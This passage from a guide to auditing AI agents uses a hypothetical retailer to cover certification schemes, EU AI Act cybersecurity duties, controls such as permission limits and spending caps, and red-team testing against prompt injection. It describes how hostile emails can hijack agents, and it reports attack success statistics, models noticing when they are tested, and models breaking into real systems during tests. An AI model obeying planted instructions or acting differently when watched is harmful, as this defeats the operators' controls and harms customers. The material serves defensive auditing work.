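The bodies that accredit ISO/IEC 42001 auditors are separate from the organisations that wrote the standard. Zeltser points out that AIUC accredits AIUC-1 auditors itself. BSI audits companies under both schemes, so a buyer may see its name on both reports even though the supervision of auditors differs considerably between the two schemes. Sensiba announced a provisional accreditation, which suggests that AIUC doesn't give every auditor full status immediately, but AIUC still decides who gets it.

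Zeltser also objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The supplier therefore decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data to include. A supplier with a safe chatbot and a risky refund agent could get only the chatbot certified and put the badge on its home page. Companies also choose the scope of ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 audits, but this may be more misleading with AIUC-1 because its selling point is that it covers the agent itself.

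The most serious criticism is that AIUC has a financial conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. The security researcher Zack Korman, whose argument Zeltser reports, sees this conflict at every step. A strict tester loses customers for both the certificate and the insurance. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

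AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. This argument has some merit, since an insurer has to pay claims, whereas a rating agency didn't have to pay when a bond it had rated highly went bad.

But according to Mindgard, AIUC designs the policies, sets the prices and earns commission, while a licensed insurance company pays the claims. Suppose a policy costs $100,000, AIUC earns a $15,000 commission plus a bonus of up to $5,000 if claims stay low, and a hijacked agent then causes a $2 million loss. AIUC loses the bonus but keeps the commission. The founders' argument depends more on the insurance company, which could refuse to back further policies after a few such losses. That would be a real penalty, but only after customers had relied on the certificates.

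Support from other organisations is also less independent than it looks. According to Schellman's announcement, the Cloud Security Alliance and the law firm Orrick were among those that helped to develop AIUC-1. The Alliance was therefore partly endorsing its own work when it decided to include the mark in its registry.

The tests are still useful. An agent that has faced several hundred attacks is probably safer than one that has faced none, and many suppliers can offer no such evidence. Zeltser advises buyers to treat the report as useful evidence, to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data it covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also advises them to look closely at the safety and society domains, where documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements. For example, one control on CompliancePoint's list, on preventing the use of AI for cyberattacks,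 is to "implement or document" guardrails. A retailer worried about a dishonest employee using its security agent against others needs to know whether the supplier implemented guardrails or only documented them.

### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). It is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine, expects a full launch in early 2027.

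Combining a SOC 2 audit with AIUC's testing makes sense because each covers something the other tends to miss. A SOC 2 auditor might confirm that the supplier promptly removes former employees' access, while AIUC's testers try to talk the agent into issuing a refund. The accountants who perform SOC 2 audits also have professional rules on evidence and independence, and can lose their licences for breaking them.

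Whether this answers Korman's objection depends on who does the testing. If AIUC continues to run the attacks, issue the certificate and sell the insurance, an accountant's report changes little about its incentives. The report could make matters worse, since buyers may assume that the accountants vouch for the attack tests. Until the final terms are public, the retailer should ask for both reports separately and check that they cover the same agent over the same dates.

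### What the EU AI Act requires on cybersecurity

The options so far are voluntary unless a contract or regulator demands one. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is law. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers have to include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack:

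- tampering with training data or with ready-made components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality, such as extracting private data from the model
- exploitation of flaws in the model.

Prompt injection isn't listed by name, but it falls under both the general duty to resist outsiders and the category of attacks that use crafted inputs.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment from July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a further compromise to limit overlap between the Act and those laws, particularly the machinery law.

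Neither of the retailer's agents is likely to count as high-risk. Answering email and paying refunds are not on the Act's list, and the security agent protects a shop's network rather than critical infrastructure. But a tool that ranks job applicants would count, and the retailer might well have one. The provider of that tool must meet Article 15. The retailer, as the deployer, has other duties, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring how the tool works.

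Article 15's requirement of "appropriate" cybersecurity is difficult to audit because it sets no maximum attack success rate. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the details, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. A voluntary certificate doesn't create that presumption. Mindgard, for example, notes that AIUC-1 certification will not by itself demonstrate compliance with the Act, although much of the evidence may be reusable.

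### Which option answers which question

| Question | Where to start | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the supplier manage its AI risks in an organised way? | ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether a given agent resists attack |
| Did the supplier's ordinary security controls work last year? | SOC 2 Type II | Whether the agent follows planted instructions |
| Which controls belong to us and which to our suppliers? | AI Controls Matrix | Whether anyone operates them |
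| Which controls should a US government contractor add for AI? | NIST's overlays, once complete | Who will check them |
| Does this system meet a security baseline from design to retirement? | ETSI EN 304 223 | How independent the assessment was |
| Has anyone attacked this agent recently? | AIUC-1, with the latest quarterly results | Whether it covers our tools and settings |
| Is our hiring tool secure enough for EU law? | Article 15 and the recognised European standards | What counts as "appropriate" |
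| Can hostile emails cost us more than $5,000 in a day? | Our own refund policy | Any risk that the policy overlooks |

For the support agent, the retailer should ask the supplier for a recent SOC 2 Type II report and the results of attack tests, with or without an AIUC-1 certificate. It should spend its own audit budget on the refund tool, the approval screen and the daily cap, because a supplier's certificate is unlikely to cover the retailer's settings. The retailer needs the same evidence about the security agent's resistance to hijacking. But none of these options measures how many intruders the agent catches, so the retailer has to set its own minimum recall and maximum number of false alarms for that audit.

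## Checking the controls that limit misuse

The retailer wants to rely on the claim that hostile emails cannot cost it more than $5,000 in a day. Its payment software now adds up the refunds that no person has approved and stops paying them once the day's total reaches $5,000. The claim depends on that cap and several other controls around the support agent. The auditor checks the design and operation of each control.

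### Why permission limits hold when the model is deceived

Suppose a hostile email causes the support agent to try to change a customer's bank details. The agent sends the request to the payment service with its credential, the code that identifies the agent. The service checks the credential's permissions, which cover refunds but not changes to bank details, and refuses the request. The service never processes the email, so the email's wording doesn't affect the decision.

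Filters and training only make it less likely that the model will send a harmful request. If a filter misses one hostile email in 1,000, an attacker who sends 1,000 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. But a harmful request will fail if the agent lacks the permission it requires, however many emails the attacker sends.

Instructing a model to act safely is an even weaker control. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) instructed three language models to seek approval before any dangerous action, but they still permitted 78% of the dangerous operations. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, so an auditor who sees a model refuse once has little evidence that it will refuse again.

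Jing then put the checks in separate software between the agent and the computer. In a benchmark of 313 cases, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% to 7.7%. Attacks can still succeed if people write limits badly or leave gaps in them. Jing's tests also exposed four defects in the software that a design review had missed. These figures come from one researcher's own system and test cases, so the retailer should not expect the same percentages.

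A limit also doesn't prevent misuse of the actions it allows. The support agent is allowed to pay small refunds, so a deceived agent can keep paying them until it reaches the cap.

Limits also block some legitimate work, and staff who find a limit too annoying will ask someone to remove it. Jing's software refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. If the support agent handled 1,000 legitimate requests a day and its limits blocked the same share, 111 would go to clerks. At five minutes each, that is more than nine hours of work a day. The retailer's requests are more uniform than Jing's test cases, so the real figure may be much lower, but the owner should measure it.

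*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and partner agencies, gives the strictest advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out both of the retailer's agents, since one opens customer accounts and the other can disconnect payment servers. The retailer has accepted more risk than the agencies advise, so its auditor has good reason to be demanding about the controls.

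### The controls and their evidence

| Control | What it prevents | Document that shows the design | Record that shows it operated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity and least privilege | A hijacked agent using access it never needed | List of each agent's role and permitted actions | Export of live permissions; log of refused requests |
| Short-lived credentials | Long use of a stolen key | Policy on how long credentials last | Issue and expiry times |
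| Untrusted text kept apart from authority | Planted instructions reaching the part that acts | Diagram of how data moves | Messages that passed between the parts |
| Human approval | Costly or irreversible mistakes | Approval policy and delegation record | Approver, time and details of each action |
| Isolation and limits on outgoing connections | Data leaks and spread to other systems | Network diagram and list of allowed addresses | Live firewall rules; log of blocked connections |
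| Vetting of outside components | Unsafe or altered models and tools | Approved list, with versions | Review of each version; list of what is installed |
| Limits on rate and spending | Large losses from many small actions | The limits and the reasons for them | Running totals and refusals |
| Logs | Actions that nobody can trace | List of what each entry must contain | The entries, matched against payments |
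| Shutdown | Harm that continues after someone notices it | Shutdown procedure | Timed results of drills |

### Identity, permissions and credentials

Each agent needs its own account. If both of the retailer's agents log in as a shared "automation" user, whoever hijacks the support agent can also disconnect servers, and the logs won't show which agent did it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of agents and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running. An auditor can make the same comparison in an afternoon.

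Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. It usually fails gradually, as people add permissions without removing any. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts to avoid delays, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions.

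The auditor can look for excess permissions by comparing those an agent holds with those it uses. Suppose a customer support agent holds 14 permissions and has used six in the past 90 days. Its owner should justify the other eight or remove them. The auditor should then use the agent's credential to attempt something forbidden, such as opening the account of a customer who hasn't written in, because a refusal is much better evidence that the limits work than a list of permissions is.

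Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. A thief who takes 100 refunds of $190 over eight hours gets $19,000. At the same rate, they would get only about $600 from a credential that expires after 15 minutes.

However, the agent needs some way to obtain new credentials, and the control often fails here. If a permanent password for renewing them sits in a configuration file, a thief can copy it and renew them indefinitely. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) therefore include a check that software fetches its keys from a secrets manager, a protected store for credentials. The auditor should also try an expired test credential, because some services store an earlier approval and don't check again.

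### Keeping untrusted text away from the authority to act

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) include a check for markers that separate a customer's text from the operator's instructions. These markers are worth having, but they only make hijacking less likely.

A stronger design splits the agent in two. One part reads the email but has no tools. It fills in a form with an order number, an amount and a reason chosen from a fixed list. The other part holds the refund tool and sees only the form. Ordinary software checks that the order belongs to the sender and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. The form has no field for a different card number, so an instruction to pay another card can't reach the part that issues refunds. This design doesn't stop a customer from lying about a broken kettle, but that risk existed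 before AI.

This control fails when somebody adds a "notes" box to make the form more helpful. The auditor should read a sample of completed forms and look for free text.

*Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a looser version, in which the part that reads untrusted material sends short hints to the part that acts. Developers can adjust how much the hints may contain, trading security against usefulness. In tests, the design kept much of the original agent's usefulness and substantially reduced successful attacks, but it has no formal guarantee. The retailer has little reason to accept that risk for its support agent, because refund details fit on a form. Its security agent needs clues from free text, so hints may be a reasonable compromise there.

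### Human approval

The model should not decide which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners leave that decision to the system's designers or operators. If the support agent judged whether a refund was important enough to need a clerk's approval, a planted instruction could make it skip that step. The payment software should instead decide whether approval is needed, based on the refund amount.

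An approval should also cover exactly what the clerk saw, and work only once. Early versions of Jing's software let an agent change an action after its approval, or use the same approval again. At the retailer, the approval record should contain the order, the amount, the card and the clerk's name, and the payment software should compare these details with the refund before paying it.

Two common causes of failure are tired clerks who approve everything and a bad default for requests that nobody answers. The auditor should therefore submit at least four test refunds. A clerk approves the first, which should then go through. The clerk rejects the second, the auditor alters the third after approval, and everyone ignores the fourth. None of the last three should result in a payment.

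### Isolation and outside components

Isolation confines an agent to its own part of the network, so a hijacker cannot use it to reach other systems. Limits on outgoing connections stop the agent from sending data to an outsider's server. The support agent needs to contact only the mail server, the customer database and the payment service, so its firewall can block all other connections.

Two versions of Jing's system differed only in whether they had a sandbox, which restricts what a program can access on a computer. Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time without the sandbox and 7.7% with it. An auditor who examined only the system's approval rules would have missed one of its most useful controls.

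The usual failure is a list of allowed addresses that is too broad. An administrator may permit a whole cloud-storage service because one report goes there, although anyone can rent space on it. The agent can also leak customer data by putting it in an email reply. The auditor should try to connect from the agent's environment to a harmless address outside the list, then check that the firewall blocked and recorded the attempt. The auditor also has to test the limits on what the email tool can send, and to whom.

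Vetting covers third-party models, plug-ins, and tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent. A malicious component may have nearly the same name as a legitimate one. A tool's description also matters, because agents choose persuasively described tools more often. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends an approved list of tools and versions that staff check regularly, with plain descriptions in a standard format.

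Vetting often fails after the first approval. For example, a plug-in might pass review in March, update itself in April, and run an unexamined version for the rest of the year. The auditor should get the list of installed components from the live system and compare it with the list of approved versions. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests also checking product documents, partnership agreements and user permissions to find components missing from both lists. The retailer's security agent currently fails this control because its supplier changes the model without asking.

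### Limits on rate and spending

Besides the daily cap on refunds, the retailer needs a limit on account lookups. With a limit of 50 an hour, a hijacker could see at most 400 customers' records in an eight-hour night, and the retailer could work out the cost of the worst case. A third limit should cap the agent's computing costs, because some attacks just make it do a lot of expensive work.

These limits usually fail where one time period or category ends and another begins. If the refund cap resets at midnight, an attacker can take $5,000 at 11:50 p.m. and another $5,000 at 12:05 a.m. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period prevents this. If refunds and store credit have separate caps, an attacker can take the full amount of each.

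A cap that is too low will stop legitimate refunds in the January rush. The owner may then raise it for two weeks and forget to lower it, so the auditor should ask for a record of every change to the cap during the audit period, with the reason and the end date.

### Logs

A log lets people notice misuse, stop it and work out what happened, but it doesn't prevent anything by itself. For each refund, the retailer needs to record which agent acted, which email prompted it, whose standing instructions it was following, what it asked the refund tool to do, who approved the action and what happened next. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also wants organisations to keep the prompts that agents create, along with inputs and outputs throughout the workflow. These records matter when one agent instructs another.

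The agent should not be able to edit or delete its log. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

Logs can also lose entries without anyone attacking them. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, about 10% of the records disappeared, and with eight programs, 31% did. The retailer could therefore have its least complete records for a busy January, the period it most needs to examine.

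The auditor should trace records in both directions. Looking for the log entries of 25 payments from the bank's list will reveal missing entries, and looking for the payments behind 25 log entries will reveal refunds that the log records but the customer never received.

### Shutdown

The retailer's duty managers can stop either agent by cancelling its credentials. The written procedure should cover who can do this, how, and what happens to work in progress. The best record is one from a drill, showing the time of the order to stop and the time of the agent's last action.

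Suppose a manager stops the support agent at 2:10 a.m., but its last refund goes out at 2:24. This could happen because the payment service accepts cancelled credentials until they expire, or because the agent had already submitted a queue of refunds. Both faults are easy to miss if the drill ends when the screen shows "Stopped". The auditor should choose the time of the drill, preferably at night, and watch the payments as well as the screen.

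### Which evidence to trust

In most cases, an auditor can rank the evidence for a control from strongest to weakest. For the $5,000 cap, it would look like this:

1. **Re-performance.** The auditor submits test refunds until the total passes $5,000 and sees whether the software refuses the next one.
2. **System records.** The payment log shows each day's total and any refunds that the software refused.
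3. **Documents.** The refund policy sets the cap at $5,000.
4. **Interviews.** The head of customer service says that there is a cap.

The second item is easy to misread. If the highest daily total all year was $3,100, the log contains no breach, but it doesn't show that the cap works either, because no daily total reached it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) similarly says in its manual for financial auditors that finding no errors in the accounts does not show that the controls over them are effective.

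The PCAOB's *AS 1105* explains some of the reasons for this order. Evidence that auditors obtain themselves is more reliable than evidence they get indirectly, and evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is more reliable than evidence from the company's own files. An auditor who uses the company's records must test whether they are accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep them accurate and complete. At the retailer, this means getting the list of refunds from the bank and exporting the cap's setting from the live system instead of relying on a screenshot, which could be old.

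Gathering more weak evidence of the same kind doesn't make up for its weakness. Ten managers who all believe the cap is in place may have learned of it from the same policy. Watching people work has a different drawback, because a clerk is likely to check refunds more carefully with an auditor in the room.

Interviews still help auditors decide what to test. For example, if a clerk mentions that old requests "seem to clear themselves" after a holiday, the auditor has good reason to test what happens to requests that nobody reviews.

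### Testing a sample of 60 refunds

The auditor wants to know whether the approval rule worked from January to June, when the support agent paid 6,000 refunds above $200. The auditor gets the full list of these refunds from the bank, draws 60 at random and looks for an approval for each one.

Before starting, the auditor should define a failure as any refund paid without an authorised, named person first approving that amount. Under GAO's rules, a missing record also counts as a failure unless the auditor can establish the approval in some other way. The auditor and the retailer also need to agree on the highest failure rate they will tolerate, which here is 5%, the rate GAO often uses.

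All 60 refunds turn out to have a proper approval. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of drawing 60 good refunds would be (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%

The result just meets the 5% limit. GAO's table requires at least 58 items for the same confidence and tolerance. But 4.9% of the 6,000 refunds is about 290, so even if every refund in the sample was approved, hundreds of others may not have been.

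Now suppose that one of the 60 had no approval. The upper bound is then the rate at which the chance of drawing no more than one bad refund is 5%:

(1 − p)^60 + 60p(1 − p)^59 = 0.05, so p is about 7.7%

That is about 460 refunds, and the control fails the test. The retailer may ask the auditor to enlarge the sample, hoping the failure was bad luck. A sample of 93 with one failure would have passed if the auditor had planned it from the start. But if the auditor draws the extra 33 only after seeing a failure, a control with a true failure rate of 5% has two chances to pass. Its overall chance of passing rises to about 7.3%, so the auditor can no longer claim 95% confidence. GAO generally advises against enlarging a sample this way.

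For this control, the auditor can check all 6,000 refunds instead of only a sample. The PCAOB allows auditors to test every item when they can automate the work, and a short program can match each refund with its approval. The auditor still needs the sample for questions that take judgement, such as whether the clerk had the authority to approve the refund or whether the order was genuine.

The largest refunds and those paid on holidays are also worth examining, because trouble is more likely there. The auditor cannot use the failure rate among these hand-picked refunds to estimate the rate for the rest. The program should also add up all the refunds on each order to catch split claims.

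### Writing up the exception

The unapproved refund was for $640. Its status was "Approved", but the field for the approver's name contained "timeout". The auditor searched all 6,000 refunds for the same word and found 37 more. The first had turned up in a random sample of 60, which had only about a 32% chance of including any of the 38.

GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, part of the US government's auditing standards, divides a finding into criteria, condition, cause and effect. The retailer's auditor adds severity, an owner and dates:

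| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | An authorised person must approve every refund above $200 before payment. |
| Condition | The payment software released 38 refunds, worth $17,900, that nobody had approved. All left during one four-day holiday weekend. |
| Cause | In January, an administrator set the approval screen to approve any request that had waited 72 hours. The company's change procedure does not cover the screen's settings, so nobody reviewed this one. |
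| Effect | All 38 claims were valid, so the retailer lost nothing. But the software treated these refunds as approved and left them out of the $5,000 daily cap. An attacker who obtained 100 refunds of $640 in this way would have taken $64,000. |
| Severity | High |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| Repair | Turn off automatic approval by 8 July. Make the software reject expired requests and bring the screen's settings under the change procedure by 14 August. |
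| Retest | By 30 September, the auditor leaves a test refund unanswered for more than 72 hours and confirms that no money leaves. |

The auditor can defend the "high" rating if the head of customer service objects that the retailer lost nothing. Under the PCAOB's rules for financial audits, severity depends on how likely the control is to fail and how large the resulting error could be, whether or not one has occurred. Here, anyone who knew the holiday calendar could have had refunds paid without approval, and the fault also defeated the cap meant to limit the loss.

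The cause of a finding deserves as much care as its severity. If the auditor had written "administrator error", the retailer would probably have retrained the administrator but left the approval screen outside the change procedure, so someone else could have made the same mistake.

The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to check that every finding has a repair plan with an owner, a status and evidence of completion. If the head of customer service wants to postpone this repair, someone has to formally accept the risk in the meantime. The chief operating officer would have to sign that acceptance, because the possible loss of $64,000 exceeds the $10,000 that a system owner may accept.

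## Testing a system against attackers who try to hijack it

The auditor's test refunds show whether the retailer's controls block the payments they should. They don't show how often a stranger can talk the support agent into requesting such a payment, or whether a determined attacker would find a route that nobody had listed. The retailer needs a red team of authorised attackers to test both. The team reports its attack success rate and describes each attack that worked, so that the retailer can repair the fault.

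### Permission and a sealed test setting

Before anyone sends a hostile email, the retailer and the testers should sign an authorisation. Without one, the testers may be breaking computer crime law. The authorisation should name the systems, accounts and dates, what the testers may attempt, who can stop the test at any hour, and what happens afterwards to the attacks that worked.

The retailer can't authorise attacks on other companies' computers, so the agent's supplier and the company that hosts the model must also agree to the test. Otherwise the hosting company might notice the hostile prompts, mistake the retailer for a criminal and suspend its account, which would also shut down the real support agent.

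The testers should attack a copy of the support agent that cannot reach anything real. The copy has invented customers, a mock payment service and a mail server that delivers only to the testers' own mailboxes. Its credentials should be useless outside the copy, so that one wrong network setting doesn't give the agent access to the real payment service. An engineer should try to reach the live customer database and a harmless outside website from inside the copy, and confirm that both attempts fail. Telling the agent that it is in a simulation is no substitute for this separation, since AI companies' models have broken into real systems during tests after a setup error.

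The copy may differ from the live agent, so the engineer should also export the settings of both and list every difference in model version, standing instructions, tools, permissions and filters. The auditor then tests the real payment software separately, with small authorised refunds.

The copy also needs to look real, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examines the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, Anthropic linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The audit covered the model's own conduct, not hijacking, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the awareness changed behaviour. Still,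 an agent that reads mail from "Test Customer 14" may be more careful than usual, and realistic names and order histories take little effort to create.

### Goals, scoring and access

The retailer's inventory already lists the worst plausible misuse of each agent, so the testers can take their goals from it:

| Agent | Attacker's goal | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Take money | The mock payment service pays a refund that the order doesn't justify |
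| Support agent | Steal customer records | An invented customer's phone number arrives in a tester's mailbox |
| Security agent | Hide a break-in | The agent closes the alert from a staged intrusion |
| Security agent | Stop sales | The mock network receives an order to disconnect the payment servers |

Each success is a harm that a program can detect in the records. A hostile email that makes the support agent reply in verse doesn't count, because the retailer has lost nothing. If the agent writes a normal reply but sends $190 to a stranger, a person who reads only the replies will miss the attack. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a similar approach. To succeed, an attack has to extract sensitive user information. Google measures each attack across many different conversations, because a real attacker doesn't know what the user has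 been discussing.

The retailer should give the testers the agent's standing instructions and a list of its tools. Without these, testers spend much of their time learning what a former employee already knows. The report should state whether the testers could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that attacks were stronger when the attacker could read this reasoning.

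### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses a list of hostile messages prepared in advance. It takes little effort to run and repeat, so it suits a quick check after a software update. An adaptive attacker uses the system's responses to adjust each new attempt, as a criminal would.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing defences on old collections of attacks that worked against earlier models. Its researchers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences by using human attackers and automated ones that adapted to each defence.

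*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model's instructions. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Under default safety settings, the attacker extracted all the secrets from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 within 10 rounds, and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a later round. Reporting only the first round could have made any of these models look much safer.

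One defence, ordinary software that checked each response before the user received it, held through 15,000 attacks. A program can search a reply for a known secret, but a dishonest refund is harder to detect. The closest equivalent for the retailer is payment software that compares each refund with the order.

The attacker's strength also matters. *Agent Swarms* ran its automated attacker on models of increasing ability, the strongest being Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Across 80 scenarios, an existing attack program succeeded in two, while the paper's own attacker succeeded in six with no more than 25 queries to the defending model. A ready-made database of strategies helped weaker attackers more than stronger ones. A retailer choosing a testing company should therefore ask which model will run the attacks and how many tries it gets, since these are more informative than the size of the company's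 attack library.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers send the support agent 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. By the same calculation as for the sample of refunds, the retailer can be 95% confident that the attack success rate is below about 1%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 tests without a success. Writing 3,000 emails by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 500 hours, so a program will have to write most of them.

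A rate of 1% sounds low, but attackers can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Tests without a success | Upper bound on p | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
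| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |

The retailer can also start with the risk it will accept and calculate how many tests it needs. If it wants an attacker with 100 tries to have no more than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, p must be below about 0.05%, and showing this takes roughly 5,840 tests without a success.

Whether that is worth paying for depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants one customer's address may need to succeed only once. A bad refund costs at most $200, and the payment software limits total refunds to $5,000 a day, whatever the attack's success rate. The retailer should therefore spend more of its testing budget on customer records than on refunds, and agree on a pass mark for each goal before the test starts.

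The formula assumes that each try is independent and resembles the testers' own, neither of which is likely in practice. If the testers wrote ten emails and sent each one 30 times with a different customer's name, they have closer to ten independent tests than 300, and ten tests give an upper bound of about 26%.

An adaptive attacker violates the assumption more seriously, because they can learn from each failure and reuse a success. At a rate of 0.1%, a criminal needs 1,000 emails on average to find one that works. If that email then works half the time, the next 1,000 copies produce about 500 refunds instead of the one predicted by the formula's constant rate, and only the cap limits the loss.

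The formula can also overstate the risk. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 when the model operated a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have had a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. This is probably because some tasks were easy to hijack while others withstood every attempt. A retailer should therefore ask for the measured results after one, ten and 100 attempts on each goal, and use the formula only when nobody has measured them.

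### What a large public competition found

Competitions can attract more attackers than most retailers could hire. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with $40,000 in prizes, run by the testing company Gray Swan with support from AI developers and the British and US governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each contestant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, a file or part of a web page, that an agent would read while doing a job for its user.

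In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a second judge scored the reply. By this definition, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, and the company that trained a model seemed to matter more than its capability. Successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks. One attack template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

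The researchers call their rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to a single-turn attack, because contestants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates average the attempts of experts and beginners, and the researchers suggest that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a skilled attacker might succeed more than 0.5% of the time against the best model. Contestants also couldn't continue the conversation, whereas someone attacking the support agent can answer its reply with another email.

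Developers have since released newer models. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

### What developers report about current models

Developers publish test results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) separates direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile instruction, from indirect attacks, in which the instruction appears in material the agent reads. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. The figure for indirect attacks is the relevant one for the support agent.

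Other OpenAI models did less well on indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of 3.77% for attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports the result for GPT-6 Sol, a sister model of GPT-6 Astra. The last column below applies the formula for repeated tries:

| Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Chance of a success in 100 independent tries |
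|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 94.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 19% |

OpenAI may have changed the test between these results, so small differences mean little. But the results for the two GPT-6 models differ by a factor of about fourteen. A supplier that advertises "GPT-6" could switch from Astra to Sol and undo most of the improvement without changing its advertising.

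OpenAI averages these results over all queries to the model. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse, OpenAI also uses a stricter measure, which the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts. For indirect attacks too, a retailer would learn more from this measure than from an average, because it accounts for attackers who keep trying.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks worsen, partly corrected the problem, and saw more signs that the model recognised tests. Both findings are good reasons not to assume that GPT-6 Astra's 99.79% applies to its successor, although neither measures hijacking.

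Anthropic's June results for Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same line as Fable 5.2, varied by test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, but scored between two of the company's other models on tests of coding and computer use.

Results for Google's models show the same problem. SecurityWeek reports that in Google DeepMind's tests of an email assistant, the success rate of one adaptive attack fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. But contestants succeeded in only 8.5% of their attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The automated attacker kept refining its attempts until one worked, while the competition counted every attempt, including beginners' failures. Both numbers are valid, but a buyer couldn't judge which developer's system was more secure by comparing one's 53.6% with another's 8.5%.

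### Why a model's score does not carry over

The support agent's supplier may quote the underlying model's score as if it applied to the agent. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure results in OpenAI's own test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

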